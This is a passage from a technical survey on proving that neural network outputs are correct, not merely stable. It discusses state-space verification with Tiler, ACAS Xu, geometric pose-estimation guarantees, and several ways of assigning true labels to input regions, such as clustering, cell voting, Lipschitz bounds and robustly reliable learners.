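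Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, and it kept the recorded label on 99.99% of them under attack at a radius of 0.031, about four times the radius of 2/255. Training on the test images is not a fair test of learning, and they used attacks rather than certificates, but the result shows that the recorded labels allow a score far above 67%. The 67% ceiling depends on the assumption that classes overlap among images outside the dataset, and the separation argument depends on the opposite assumption.

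Zhang and Sun reply that overlap is inevitable because taking or compressing a photograph loses information. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images gave inconsistent labels to more than a third of them. This is reasonable evidence that some overlap exists, but it probably exaggerates the amount, because a single careless answer can make an image's labels inconsistent. Their estimates of the ordinary Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, are only 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the estimated loss in certified accuracy comes from the blurring.

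Zhang and Sun also scored their own networks under a stricter rule, which requires predictions for the neighbours of each test image to be correct, not just constant. The CIFAR-10 score fell from 60.12% to 54.26%, and the FashionMNIST score, at a radius of 0.1, fell from 73.78% to 41.66%. In principle, this is the comparison needed to assess region correctness. But the true labels of the CIFAR-10 neighbours are unlikely to have come from other photographs, since the closest differently labelled training images are 27 times the radius apart. The 54.26% score presumably depends on the same density estimate as the ceiling.

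### A different radius for each input

If some images are ambiguous and others are clear, one radius can't suit them all. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four points in a plane. On the left, a point at height 0.9 belongs to one class and a point at height 1.1 to the other. On the right, the heights are 0.9 and 2. The pair on the left limits a radius shared by all four points to 0.1, although the pair on the right alone would allow 0.55.

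They use the margin rate, the share of inputs within r of the ideal classifier's boundary, to measure how much a shared radius r can reduce accuracy. On the line, it is 8% for r = 0.4 and 1% for r = 0.05. They prove that the error rate of the most robust classifier at radius r exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at most the margin rate. An engineer who knew the margin rate could therefore choose a radius that reduces accuracy only slightly. But the few inputs close to the boundary would still have regions that include another class.

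Letting the radius vary from input to input avoids this problem. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* targets the most robust classifier among those with the best possible accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner likewise propose using the ideal classifier to set the radius at each input.

Both proposals depend on the ideal classifier, which nobody has. When every input has one true class, the ideal radius at x is the label radius. The label radius shrinks to zero where classes meet, so someone who knew it everywhere would know where they meet. With one label for each connected area, that person could classify every input correctly. Setting the ideal radius everywhere is therefore about as hard as solving the classification problem.

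Chowdhury and Urner instead estimate the radius from the nearest differently labelled example. They extend the dataset with points from these estimated regions and prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example in the extended dataset still reaches arbitrarily small error with enough data. However, the sample size that guarantees this contains the factor 3^d, where d is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10, that factor alone has 1,466 digits. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a dataset of 50,000 images, although far fewer images than it requires may be enough in practice.

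*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) also varies the radius, but it uses the largest radius at which the network can be certified at each training input, up to a preset limit on what people would notice. This radius is easy to compute because it depends on the network and not on the true class. For the same reason, a large radius does not show that the true class is constant within it.

To prove that the output is correct at a single input, it is enough to show that the label radius is larger than the certified radius, without knowing its exact value. This requires a rule that gives the true class of every input in the certified region, including inputs that no dataset contains.

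## Proofs of correctness where the true answer is known for every state

For some networks, an engineer can work out the right answer even for inputs that no dataset contains. Suppose a network estimates from an image of a road how far the camera is from the centre line. An engineer who knows the shape of the road and the optics of the camera can calculate the image the camera would take from any position. The engineer calculates each image from a known position, so they also know the correct distance for that image.

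In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) used this idea to prove that a network's output is correct, within a stated tolerance, for every input of interest. They describe this as the first such proof, since earlier work had verified only that predictions were stable around labelled points.

### From states of the world to images

The method requires a specification with three parts. The state space is the set of all situations in which the network should work. In the road example, a state consists of two numbers, the camera's sideways offset and its viewing angle. The observation process maps each state to the inputs the network receives, and in the example it is a formula for the camera. The ground-truth function gives the right answer for each state. The network in the example estimates the offset and the angle, so the right answer is the state itself.

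These three parts determine the correct output for every image that some state can produce, without anyone labelling an image. Other images have no true answer under the specification, and the proof does not cover them.

Two different states might produce the same image, so Yang and Rinard compare the prediction with every true answer the image could have and take the largest error. If cameras 10 units to the left and 10 units to the right of the centre line took identical images, the best possible prediction would be 0, with an error of 10. A small proven error therefore also shows that the images contain enough information to determine the answer.

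For a single state, the check is simple: generate the image, run the network and compare. Since there are infinitely many states, the algorithm, called Tiler, works on groups of them:

1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u.
3. Enclose all the images that the cell can produce in a box, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value.
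4. Bound the network's output over the whole box, from l' to u'.
5. Compare the two ranges. The error for any state in the cell is at most max(u' − l, u − l').

Suppose the true offset in a cell lies in [10.0, 10.1] and the network's output lies in [9.6, 10.7]. The output can be too high by at most 10.7 − 10.0 = 0.7 and too low by at most 10.1 − 9.6 = 0.5, so the error is at most 0.7. If the true offset in the cell were in [30.0, 30.1] instead, the same output range would allow an error of up to 20.5, even though the network would be equally stable.

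Robustness verifiers can already carry out the fourth step, for example by bound propagation. Yang and Rinard took a robustness verifier built by Vincent Tjeng and co-authors and changed only the quantities that it maximises and minimises. The new part of their method is the range of true answers attached to each cell.

### A camera above a road

The test scene is a flat, straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera takes 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. The camera's offset ranges from −40 to 40 units and its angle from −60° to 60°. Yang and Rinard suggest treating one unit as about 5 centimetres, which puts the camera one metre above the road and lets it move two metres to either side. The network is small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 units, and they trained it on 130,000 images generated with the same camera formula.

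A ray from a pixel through the camera's focal point meets the road at a point whose brightness is the pixel's value. As the camera moves within a cell, this point sweeps over a patch of road. The road's brightness depends only on sideways position, so the pixel's range runs from the darkest to the brightest value between the patch's leftmost and rightmost points, which can be calculated exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch that includes both bare road and a side line gives the range 0.3 to 1.0.

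Only two numbers vary within a cell, but each pixel can vary independently within the box, so most images in the box could not come from any camera position in the cell. The error limit is still valid because the network's range over the box includes its range over the real images, but the limit may be higher than necessary.

With cells 0.1 units wide and 0.1° high, the state space contains 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells. Each cell requires solving four optimisation problems, to find the lowest and highest value of each of the two outputs. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem.

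| | Offset | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of states | −40 to 40 units | −60° to 60° |
| Proven limit on the error | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Proven limit minus sampled error, for 99% of states | below 1.41 units | below 1.9° |

The true worst error in the offset must be between 9.12 units, the largest error found by sampling, and 12.66 units, the proven limit. Both figures are needed because sampling could have missed a larger error and the proven limit could have been far above the true worst error. For 99% of states, the proven limit on the offset error is below 2.65 units. Yang and Rinard found that the network did make large errors in most of the areas with a high limit.

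"Correct" here means within a tolerance, which may be too large for the purpose. An error of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, enough to matter for a car that must stay in its lane. A tolerance of 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres, covers 99% of states. Because each cell has its own limit, an engineer can see the positions where the network is unreliable and either retrain it or keep the vehicle out of those positions.

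Smaller cells give tighter limits. Even a perfect network could not get a limit below the width of the cell, because the formula compares the highest output with the lowest true answer. Smaller cells also mean more problems to solve, so Yang and Rinard tried starting with cells of size 0.2 and splitting into four only those that failed thresholds of 2.65 units and 3.69°, down to a size of 0.05. This verified 99.7% of the state space in about 9 hours, while a uniform grid of the smallest cells took 45.5 hours to verify the same share. The thresholds came from the results of the first run, so the 99.7% is evidence that the procedure is efficient, but it doesn't show that the network meets a requirement set in advance.

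### Classes instead of numbers

For a classifier, the second step records which true classes occur in the cell. The method proves the network correct there if the cell contains only one true class and the lowest possible score of that class over the box is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Otherwise, the method gives no guarantee for the cell.

The second condition implies that the prediction is constant over the box, so each verified cell amounts to a robustness certificate for a known class. In the earlier example of a line, the true class changes from A to B at 5, but the network changes its prediction at 6. The state and the input are the same number in this example. The network predicts A throughout the cell from 5.2 to 5.4, so a robustness verifier would certify it, but Tiler would not verify it because its true class is B.

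A cell from 4.9 to 5.1 contains both classes, so even a perfect classifier gets no guarantee there. Smaller cells reduce the affected part of the state space. If the engineer knows where the class changes, placing a cell edge there solves the problem.

In their second experiment, Yang and Rinard avoided mixed cells. The network classifies a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle using measurements from a LiDAR sensor, which sends out laser beams and records the distance to the first object each one hits. The sign's shape is one of the state variables, along with the sensor's distance and angle, so the researchers divided the states of each shape separately, which gave every cell one true class.

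They also included measurement noise. The noise is normally distributed, so it has no upper limit, and no finite box can contain every possible measurement. They therefore widened each range by five standard deviations on both sides. With 1,024 beams, a measurement then falls inside its box with probability above 99.9%, and the guarantee holds with that probability.

They verified 96.9% of the state space with 5,400 cells per shape, and 98.6% with 21,600. They proved that the network always recognises the triangle. For other shapes, some failures came from inputs in the box that did not look like the right sign, which smaller cells would exclude. Other misclassified inputs did look like the right sign, which suggests a real weakness in the network.

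Two states with different true classes could also produce the same input, which would then lie in the boxes of both cells. Since the network gives that input only one class, at least one of the cells would fail, so the method can't certify an answer that the input does not determine.

### When the input is the state

Specifying a network that takes input from cameras or laser sensors requires an observation process. Yang and Rinard note that networks used as controllers are easier to specify, because their inputs are usually quantities with a known meaning, such as distances and speeds. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

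Its designers calculated an avoidance strategy and stored it as a table. For each situation, the table scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table was very large, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

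The table provides true answers over regions as well as at its entries. Suppose software calculates the scores between neighbouring entries by linear interpolation in each variable. Every score inside a grid cell then lies between the lowest and highest scores at the corners, which serve as l and u in the error formula. If one instruction has the best score at every corner, it has the best score everywhere inside the cell.

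Small errors in the scores can still reverse the order of two instructions. If every score the network gives is within 0.7 of the table's, the network is guaranteed to choose the table's best instruction only where that instruction leads the second-best by more than 1.4. The designers knew this and trained the networks to preserve the table's ranking of instructions as well as its scores.

Verification researchers more often check written rules. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Guy Katz and co-authors checked rules of this kind in 2017 with one of the first solvers designed for ReLU networks. Such a rule covers a whole region of states and doesn't require a labelled centre point or an assumption that nearby inputs share an answer. But it excludes only one of the five instructions, so a network that always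 turned the aircraft the wrong way could satisfy it.

Proofs based on the table are more demanding, but they show only that the network agrees with the table. The table's strategy depends on a model of how aircraft move. The proof also takes the network's inputs as given, so if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give an instruction that is right for the reported distance but not for the actual one.

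### From simulated roads to real signs

Both experiments by Yang and Rinard used simulated measurements. Later researchers have tried to obtain similar guarantees for real cameras. In one approach, they train a generative network to turn states into realistic images, join it to the controller and verify the two together. The proof covers the images that the generator can produce, which are not guaranteed to include those from a real camera.

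Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, instead derive their image model from geometry. For a flat object with known dimensions, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking, the model calculates where each corner appears in the image and which pixels the object fills. They use the model to train networks that estimate the camera's pose, the six numbers that give its position and orientation, with a proven limit on the error. They also tested a trained network on real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and report that its estimates agreed with the proven limit.

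Santa Cruz and colleagues state the conditions for the guarantee. The object must be fully visible, and the real image may differ from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. Poses that produce the same image must also be close together. A plain round sign seen from straight ahead violates the last condition because it looks the same however far the camera is rotated about its viewing direction, so no estimator could recover that angle from the image.

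Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, reverse the calculation by starting from an image and finding a set of poses that is certain to include the true one, without a trained network. They divide the possible poses into boxes in advance and calculate, for each box, which pixels the object could light up. When an image arrives, they discard every box that could not have produced its lit pixels. They then use the positions of the object's corners to shrink the remaining boxes.

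The tests used 100 random poses in simulated runway landings and 138 real images of a road sign from an event camera. A motion-capture system measured the true poses for the real images. The calculated set contained the true pose every time. On the real images, the set filled an average of 5.54% of the volume of all poses considered, or 1.17% after basic noise removal, and each calculation took two to three seconds.

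These percentages overstate the method's precision because the volume has six dimensions. A set that shrank by the same factor in every dimension to 1.17% of the original volume would still span about 48% of the original range in each. The actual sets may be narrow in some directions and wide in others. It is also easy to guarantee only that a set contains the true pose, since the set of all poses always does, so the method's usefulness depends on the size of the set.

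### The limits of a modelled world

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Adding a third variable to the road scene, divided into 100 intervals, would increase the computing time from 15 hours to about two months on the same processors. Adding a fourth would increase it to about 17 years. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well only when there are few variables and a precise model of the observation process. Ladner and colleagues can handle six variables partly because their boxes are coarse. The 666 boxes in their road-sign experiment correspond to about three intervals per variable, whereas the two variables in the road scene are divided into 800 and 1,200 intervals.

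Every proof also depends on its camera model. The simulated road has no bends, shadows or other vehicles, and the theorem does not apply to an image that contains any of them. The model for the real signs allows noise in up to 1% of the pixels, a limit Ladner and colleagues chose after examining their own recordings. They also assume that noise never removes pixels along the edges of the sign, though they acknowledge that bad weather could hide the sign altogether.

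A user would therefore want to know whether the proof covers a given image. In their first version, Yang and Rinard knew of no practical way to decide this, even for their simple road. A longer version offers a partial test, which checks whether the image lies inside any of the boxes from the third step. The test accepted all 500 images that the camera model generated. It rejected 500 images with random changes to each pixel and 500 of a wider road with a double centre line. The test took 0.04 seconds per image when its search started from the network's prediction.

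An image can pass the test without being covered, because each box also contains images that no state can produce. The network's output for such an image is still close to its output for a covered image from the same box, so Yang and Rinard consider the boxes a good substitute for an exact test.

An exact test would not be enough either. A road twice as wide, with lines twice as wide and a camera twice as high, would produce exactly the same images as the modelled road, but every offset would be twice as large. A network that is accurate on the modelled road would report about 15 units when the true offset was 30. Nothing in the image would reveal the mistake, so someone has to measure the road and the camera.

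### Whether anyone can certify correctness

These results appear to contradict Brau and colleagues' remark that "no current paradigm comes close" to certifying correctness, which they think requires knowing the ground truth at the moment of prediction. They disagree partly about what a certificate is, since Brau and colleagues have in mind a program that takes any input to a deployed classifier and returns a guarantee for it.

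Yang and Rinard attach the ground truth to the cells before anyone uses the network, so the user does not need to know the camera's true offset at the moment of prediction. The user only needs to be justified in assuming that the image comes from the modelled road and camera. A proof of correctness therefore does not require access to the truth at that moment, and the remark by Brau and colleagues is too broad as a statement about all current methods. It is accurate for the methods that their tutorial compares, when researchers apply them to ordinary photographs with one recorded label each.

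Ladner and colleagues make the similarly broad claim that the black-box nature of neural networks prevents global guarantees of correctness. The road experiment is a counterexample, although only for a small network in a simple scene. Yasser Shoukry, one of Ladner's co-authors, also co-wrote the paper by Santa Cruz and colleagues, which gives proven error limits for neural networks over a whole range of poses.

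The objection by Brau and colleagues still partly applies, because the proofs hold only for images that come from the modelled world, and none of these methods can certify at the moment of prediction that an image does. But any proof about a physical system relies on a model of that system, so a standard that rejected conditional proofs would also reject most of engineering. The condition is reasonable where people control the scene, as they do with runway markings painted to standard dimensions.

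A more basic difficulty with photographs of cats and dogs is that there is no state space to divide into cells, because nobody has a list of variables from which to generate every possible photograph of a cat.

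## Ways to assign true labels to whole regions

When nobody can calculate the image a camera will produce, the true labels over a region have to come from another source. Researchers have tried labelled data, expert judgement and assumptions about how the true label varies. Some have replaced the true class with a weaker requirement.

These methods are easier to compare on an invented example, in which a network reads speed-limit signs from greyscale photographs with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One photograph shows a 30 sign in fog, with digits only 0.06 darker than the plate. A certificate proves that the network predicts "30" for every image whose pixels all lie within 0.05 of the photograph's. But darkening the two gaps on the left side of the 3 by 0.05 makes them almost as dark as the digits, and the sign then reads 80. If the right answer is the number that people read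 in the image, the network is wrong on some images in the certified region. A sound method for labelling regions would have to detect these errors, or at least not label the whole region "30".

### What a region label has to state

The label of a single image is just a class. A region label needs more:

- **The extent of the region.** A verifier needs an exact condition, such as "every pixel within 0.05 of this photograph".
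- **The permitted answers at each point.** Around the foggy sign, these are "30" for some images and "80" for others. Both might be acceptable where people disagree.
- **The treatment of inputs with no true class.** Lightening the digits by 0.05 nearly erases them. The label could exclude such images or require the network to report that it can't read the sign.
- **The grounds for the claim.** Someone must have a reason to believe that the permitted answers are right at points that nobody has inspected.

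*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, explains that correctness in the strict mathematical sense requires a formal specification. A specification is easy to write for a network meant to find the largest of several numbers, because a formula gives the right answer for every input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form of a specification, which pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. The verifier checks that every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

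The output condition does not mention the input, so every image in the region has the same permitted answers. An engineer would have to split the region in two to specify "30" for some images near the foggy photograph and "80" for others. Splitting it requires an exact condition for "this image reads 80", which is what the network was supposed to learn. The verifier does not check whether the specification is correct, so the specification has to be justified separately.

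### Why a general solution would be circular

If correctly labeled regions covered every possible image, they would already solve the classification problem, because one could classify any image by finding the region that contains it and reading off the label.

A better measure of distance does not avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the truth if it is always smaller within a class than between classes. They prove in Lemma 4 that such a distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

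The main part of the proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest labelled example. With one labelled example of each digit from 0 to 9, an aligned distance puts any new image of a 7 closer to the example of a 7 than to the other nine, so the classifier labels it a 7. The same is true for the other digits, so ten labelled examples are enough to classify every image of a digit correctly. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes.

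The lemma is about a distance that works for all inputs, so it does not rule out labelling one region correctly, as engineers can for a simulated road. Labelling only some regions avoids the circularity, but each label still needs to be justified.

### Clusters of examples with the same label

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose the regions. It first divides the data into clusters of nearby points using k-means, with one cluster for each class. It then runs k-means again on any cluster with more than one label, until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster defines a ball around its centre. The radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre, not the largest, because inputs near the edge are more likely to belong to another class. The main hypothesis is that every input in the ball has the cluster's label. A verifier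 checks whether the network gives that label throughout the ball.

They tested one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using about 2.7 million labelled inputs with five values each. The clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member, and the verifier had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. It proved that the network always gives the cluster's label in 18 of them, and experts on the system confirmed these regions as safe. In 9 others it excluded some of the wrong labels before it ran out of time, and in 3 it reached no result. In 6 it found inputs that received a different label. (These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four.)

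The experts also helped decide which violations were real. They advised that a counterexample should have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. With this restriction, the verifier found no violation in two of the six clusters. The experts accepted the counterexamples in the other four as genuine but minor errors.

Expert judgement could plausibly justify a region's label here because the inputs are physical quantities. Someone who understands collision avoidance can reason about a range of distances and speeds without checking each combination. However, the paper does not describe how the experts checked the 18 regions.

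The proofs also cover much less space than the clusters do. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with Euclidean distance, but their verifier could handle only ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. In five dimensions, the inputs within an ℓ1 distance r of a centre fill about 5% of the Euclidean ball of radius r.

The verifier examines only the network's scores, so it can't show that the true label is the same throughout the ball. Yet the paper states that the hypothesis follows once the verifier has shown that the network always gives the cluster's label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge the problem later in the paper, under the heading "Invalid safety regions". They write that the cluster and the network may agree on a label that is wrong for some inputs if the training data is not representative enough.

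The method did less well on images. Of the 7,553 clusters of MNIST digits, 3,029 contained a single image and so had a radius of zero. The verifier found counterexamples in each of the 10 densest clusters.

Suppose the data include many 30 signs in fog but no 80 signs in fog. The clustering then has no 80 signs to separate from the 30 signs, so a ball labelled "30" can contain images in which the gaps in the 3 are filled and it looks like an 8. An expert who looked only at the photographs in the cluster would confirm the label. This labelling relies on the unproven assumption that the label of the examples also applies to the images between them.

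### Cells assumed to contain one class

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a network will misclassify its next input. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each one, and weight each cell by how often its inputs occur in use. The calculation requires a true class for every cell, including those that contain no data.

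One method divides the input space into cells and assumes that a cell has only one true class if it is smaller than the distance between classes, which is estimated from the closest pair of differently labelled examples. In the main example used to demonstrate the method, the inputs are points in a square with sides of 1, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest pair is 0.004013 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the cells have sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

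A cell that contains labelled points takes their label. If the points have different labels, the method cautiously counts every input in the cell as an error. This rule can never apply to the data used to choose the cell size, because two points in the same cell are at most 0.004 apart, and no two points in that data with different labels are that close. Yet if the boundary between the classes runs from one side of the square to the other, it must pass through at least 250 cells, and the method treats each of them as having one class when it contains both.

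Zhao and colleagues label an empty cell by running the network under test on random points in the cell and taking the most common prediction as the truth. They justify this by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. But if the network gives the same wrong class throughout an empty cell, that class becomes the label and the estimated error there is zero. The method therefore can't detect stable errors in empty cells, and a robustness certificate misses them too.

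The table compares the ordinary test error with the estimated probability of misclassification.

| Data | Test error | Estimated misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that the dataset is a random sample of the inputs that will occur in use, so the test error already estimates the probability they want. For the sparse data, their estimate is about a tenth of the test error, and they give an upper limit of 0.83% with 97.5% confidence. They attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, but a robust network can still be wrong. The labels for the empty cells seem a more likely cause, because sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap between the estimate and the test error is much larger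 for the sparse data than for the dense data.

Images have too many dimensions for a full grid. Zhao and colleagues used another network to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, and examined only the cells where inputs were most likely to fall. They sampled images from these cells and measured how often small changes to the pixels caused errors. For both datasets, the estimate was higher than the test error, and they attribute the difference to the image networks' lack of robustness.

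They recognise that labelling cells by vote is a strong assumption, and suggest paying people to label areas where the network performs very badly, but their method does not show where those areas are. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* still uses the vote, but proposes updating the estimated distance between classes as new data arrive.

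A cell around the foggy photograph would get the label "30" from the photograph. If the version with filled gaps fell in a neighbouring empty cell, the network's predictions would label that cell "30" too. This method relies on the unproven premises that each cell has one class and that the network is usually right in the empty cells.

### A truth that changes gradually

Some true answers are numbers that change gradually with the input, such as the distance to an obstacle. For these, a limit on how fast the truth can change gives a limit on the network's error near a labelled point. Suppose the network f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the truth c has Lipschitz constant L_c. For an input x' at distance d from x,

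error at x' ≤ error at x + (L_f + L_c) · d.

Moving from x to x' changes the network's output by at most L_f · d and the true answer by at most L_c · d. In the worst case, the output and the true answer move in opposite directions, and both changes add to the error at x.

A true class, like a predicted one, changes abruptly, so it has no Lipschitz constant. But the share of people who read a speed-limit sign as 30 can change gradually. Suppose a network estimates this share with an error of 0.1 at the centre of a region. Suppose also that, per unit of distance, the estimate changes by at most L_f = 1 and the true share by at most L_c = 2. At a distance of 0.05 from the centre, the error is then at most 0.1 + (1 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.25. If the network's estimate there is 0.9, at least 65% of people would read the sign as 30.

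L_c could also establish the true class throughout the region without using the network. If 95% of people read the centre image as 30, and that share can fall by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, then at least 85% read 30 everywhere in the region. This certifies the robustness of the true label and proves that the label radius is larger than 0.05.

These numbers can't be right for the foggy sign. If filling the gaps reduces the share of people who read 30 from 95% to 5%, the truth changes by 0.9 over a distance of 0.05, so L_c is at least 18. The limit on the error is then at least 0.1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.05, which is useless because a share can't be wrong by more than 1. The method is only as reliable as the estimate of L_c, and someone who had seen only clear photographs might have thought 2 was more than high enough.

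Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for networks that learn how a physical system moves. They cover the system's possible states with small regions around measured points and take the largest error limit among these regions. Their theorem adds a term for measurement errors, but they drop it in the practical version of the algorithm and treat the recorded values as true.

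In their tests on a simulated two-joint robot arm, ordinary networks and networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit had the same average test error, but the bound on the largest error was 4.70 for the ordinary networks and 0.95 for the others. The ordinary networks may have been just as accurate everywhere, but the bound was too loose to prove it because their Lipschitz constants were about six times as large. A proof of stability therefore helps prove correctness if L_c is also known.

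Wei and colleagues call their assumption about the truth fairly weak. That is reasonable if it only means that some Lipschitz constant exists, but the calculation needs a number at least as large as the true constant. Labelled data can show that a proposed number is too small, if two nearby inputs have very different answers, but not that it is large enough, because the steepest change may lie between the measured points. For a simulated arm, the constant can be derived from the equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for how people read signs.

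Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) also distinguish ordinary verification, which bounds the output of a known network, from their aim in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, which is to bound the network's distance from an unknown true function. Their bound grows with the distance to the nearest training example and assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the true function. Their earlier method used heuristics to divide this constant among the parts of the network, and the actual error exceeded its bounds in up to 8.2% of cases. The new method removed these violations. Because a worst-case bound should never be exceeded, the earlier violations show that its validity can depend heavily on the constants used.

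Two papers on camera-guided robots and vehicles make an assumption about the error itself. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) assumes that the error changes at a limited rate near each training point, and estimates that rate in a second round of learning. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) adds a margin to the training errors, based on an estimated Lipschitz constant and on how densely the data cover the space. This approach can give much tighter limits on the error, because the error changes slowly wherever the network follows the truth closely. But the rate is estimated from samples, so the guarantee fails if they miss a place where the error rises quickly.

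### Guarantees from a known set of candidate rules

Some learners guarantee the true class wherever all the candidate rules that fit the data agree, as in the earlier example on a line. Balcan, Blum and colleagues apply this idea to training data that an attacker may have altered in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022). For each input, their learner outputs a class and a number η. The class is correct if the true rule is among the candidates and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training examples.

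Earlier guarantees against poisoning attacks covered only the stability of predictions. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines a certificate as the number of training examples an attacker must change to alter a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Suppose there are ten training points on a line, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. The five points below 5 are labeled A and the others are labeled B. The candidates are all rules that switch once from A to B.

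- If all the labels are right, the switch lies between 4.5 and 5.5, so an input at 4 must belong to A.
- If one of the ten examples may be corrupt, the switch could also lie between 3.5 and 4.5, so the learner can't guarantee the class at 4.
- At 2, the learner can guarantee A even if two examples are corrupt, because any rule that gives B there disagrees with at least three labels.

The same guarantee covers accidental labelling mistakes if their share is at most η. Balcan and colleagues also prove that their learner is essentially the best possible. If two candidates that fit the data disagree about an input, no learner can guarantee either answer.

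In their 2023 paper on altered test inputs, Balcan and colleagues show that the radius depends on how "correct" is defined. If the right answer is the true class of the image the network receives, the learner only has to establish that its answer for that image is correct. The radius is then unlimited, because it makes no difference how far an attacker moved the image from its original. If the right answer is the class of the original image, the candidates must also agree on a single class for all the points the image could have come from.

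Choosing the candidate rules is difficult. Two rules for reading speed-limit signs might both fit every labelled photograph. The first treats a gap in a digit as closed if it is nearly as dark as the rest of the digit, and the second treats it as closed only if it is at least 0.1 darker than the plate. They agree on clear photographs but differ on the foggy sign with filled gaps. A learner with both rules as candidates correctly abstains on that sign. If the second rule is the only candidate, the learner guarantees "30", which is wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on the unproven premise that the true rule is among the candidates.

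Including more rules makes that premise more likely to be true, but the rules in a set broad enough for photographs would rarely all agree. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) modifies the definition to allow useful guarantees in a case where the original gives none. Balcan and colleagues also consider the case where no rule in the set is completely right. They then guarantee only that the prediction agrees with every rule in the set that makes few errors on the training data. They leave open how to run their method efficiently for neural networks.

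### Specifications that ask for less than the true class

An engineer may be able to rule out a dangerous answer across a region without knowing the right one, provided they know that the dangerous answer is wrong throughout the region. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a traffic light. A network must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. The verifier can check each wrong answer separately, and these checks produced partial results for nine of the ACAS Xu clusters.

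For speed limits, a map could provide grounds for ruling out some answers. If a car drives only in a town where no limit is above 50, "80" is wrong for every sign it will meet, however foggy the photograph. A certificate that the network always predicts "30" in a region therefore proves that it never makes this error there. The right answer here is the number on the real sign, even if people would read the image differently. The map does not rule out an answer of "50" at a 30 sign, and the argument holds only while the car stays in the town.

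A specification can also permit several classes, as in the experiments on false alarms. Allowing "30" or "80" throughout the foggy region is easy to justify, but the specification then accepts "30" even for an image that clearly shows 80.

A specification can also compare two inputs without giving the class of either. One example in the lecture notes requires the network to give the same class to any two inputs in a region that agree in chosen positions. If those positions are the pixels of the sign, the background can't affect the answer. Even a network that answers "30" to every image would meet this requirement. Someone also has to decide which pixels belong to the sign and show that the background is irrelevant.

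### Recent proposals for perception tasks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to write specifications for images without an exact camera model. These methods let people state more requirements formally, but most do so by adding another learned network, which might also be wrong.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software that can move part of a specification into a new neural network. This network can combine several others and perform calculations on their inputs and outputs, so existing verifiers can check properties that the standard format can't express. An engineer could use this to check that a sign reader agrees with a larger reference network throughout a region. That would prove that the two networks agree, but the sign reader's correctness would still depend on the unproven premise that the reference network is right. The proof would succeed even if both networks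 wrongly read the foggy sign as 30 after someone fills the gaps. The paper leaves open how much of a specification should go into the network.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses reference images in place of written definitions. A trained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures the distance between the camera image and the reference in that form. An engineer can then state requirements such as "always avoid states resembling fire" without defining fire in terms of pixels. This is practical, but it relies on the encoder to place images with the same meaning close together. Lemma 4 applies to that distance as well. If the distance always matched the true classes, one reference image per class would be enough to classify everything. A photograph of a clear 30 sign could serve as the reference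 for the foggy one, but nobody has proved that the encoder would put the version with filled gaps closer to an 80.

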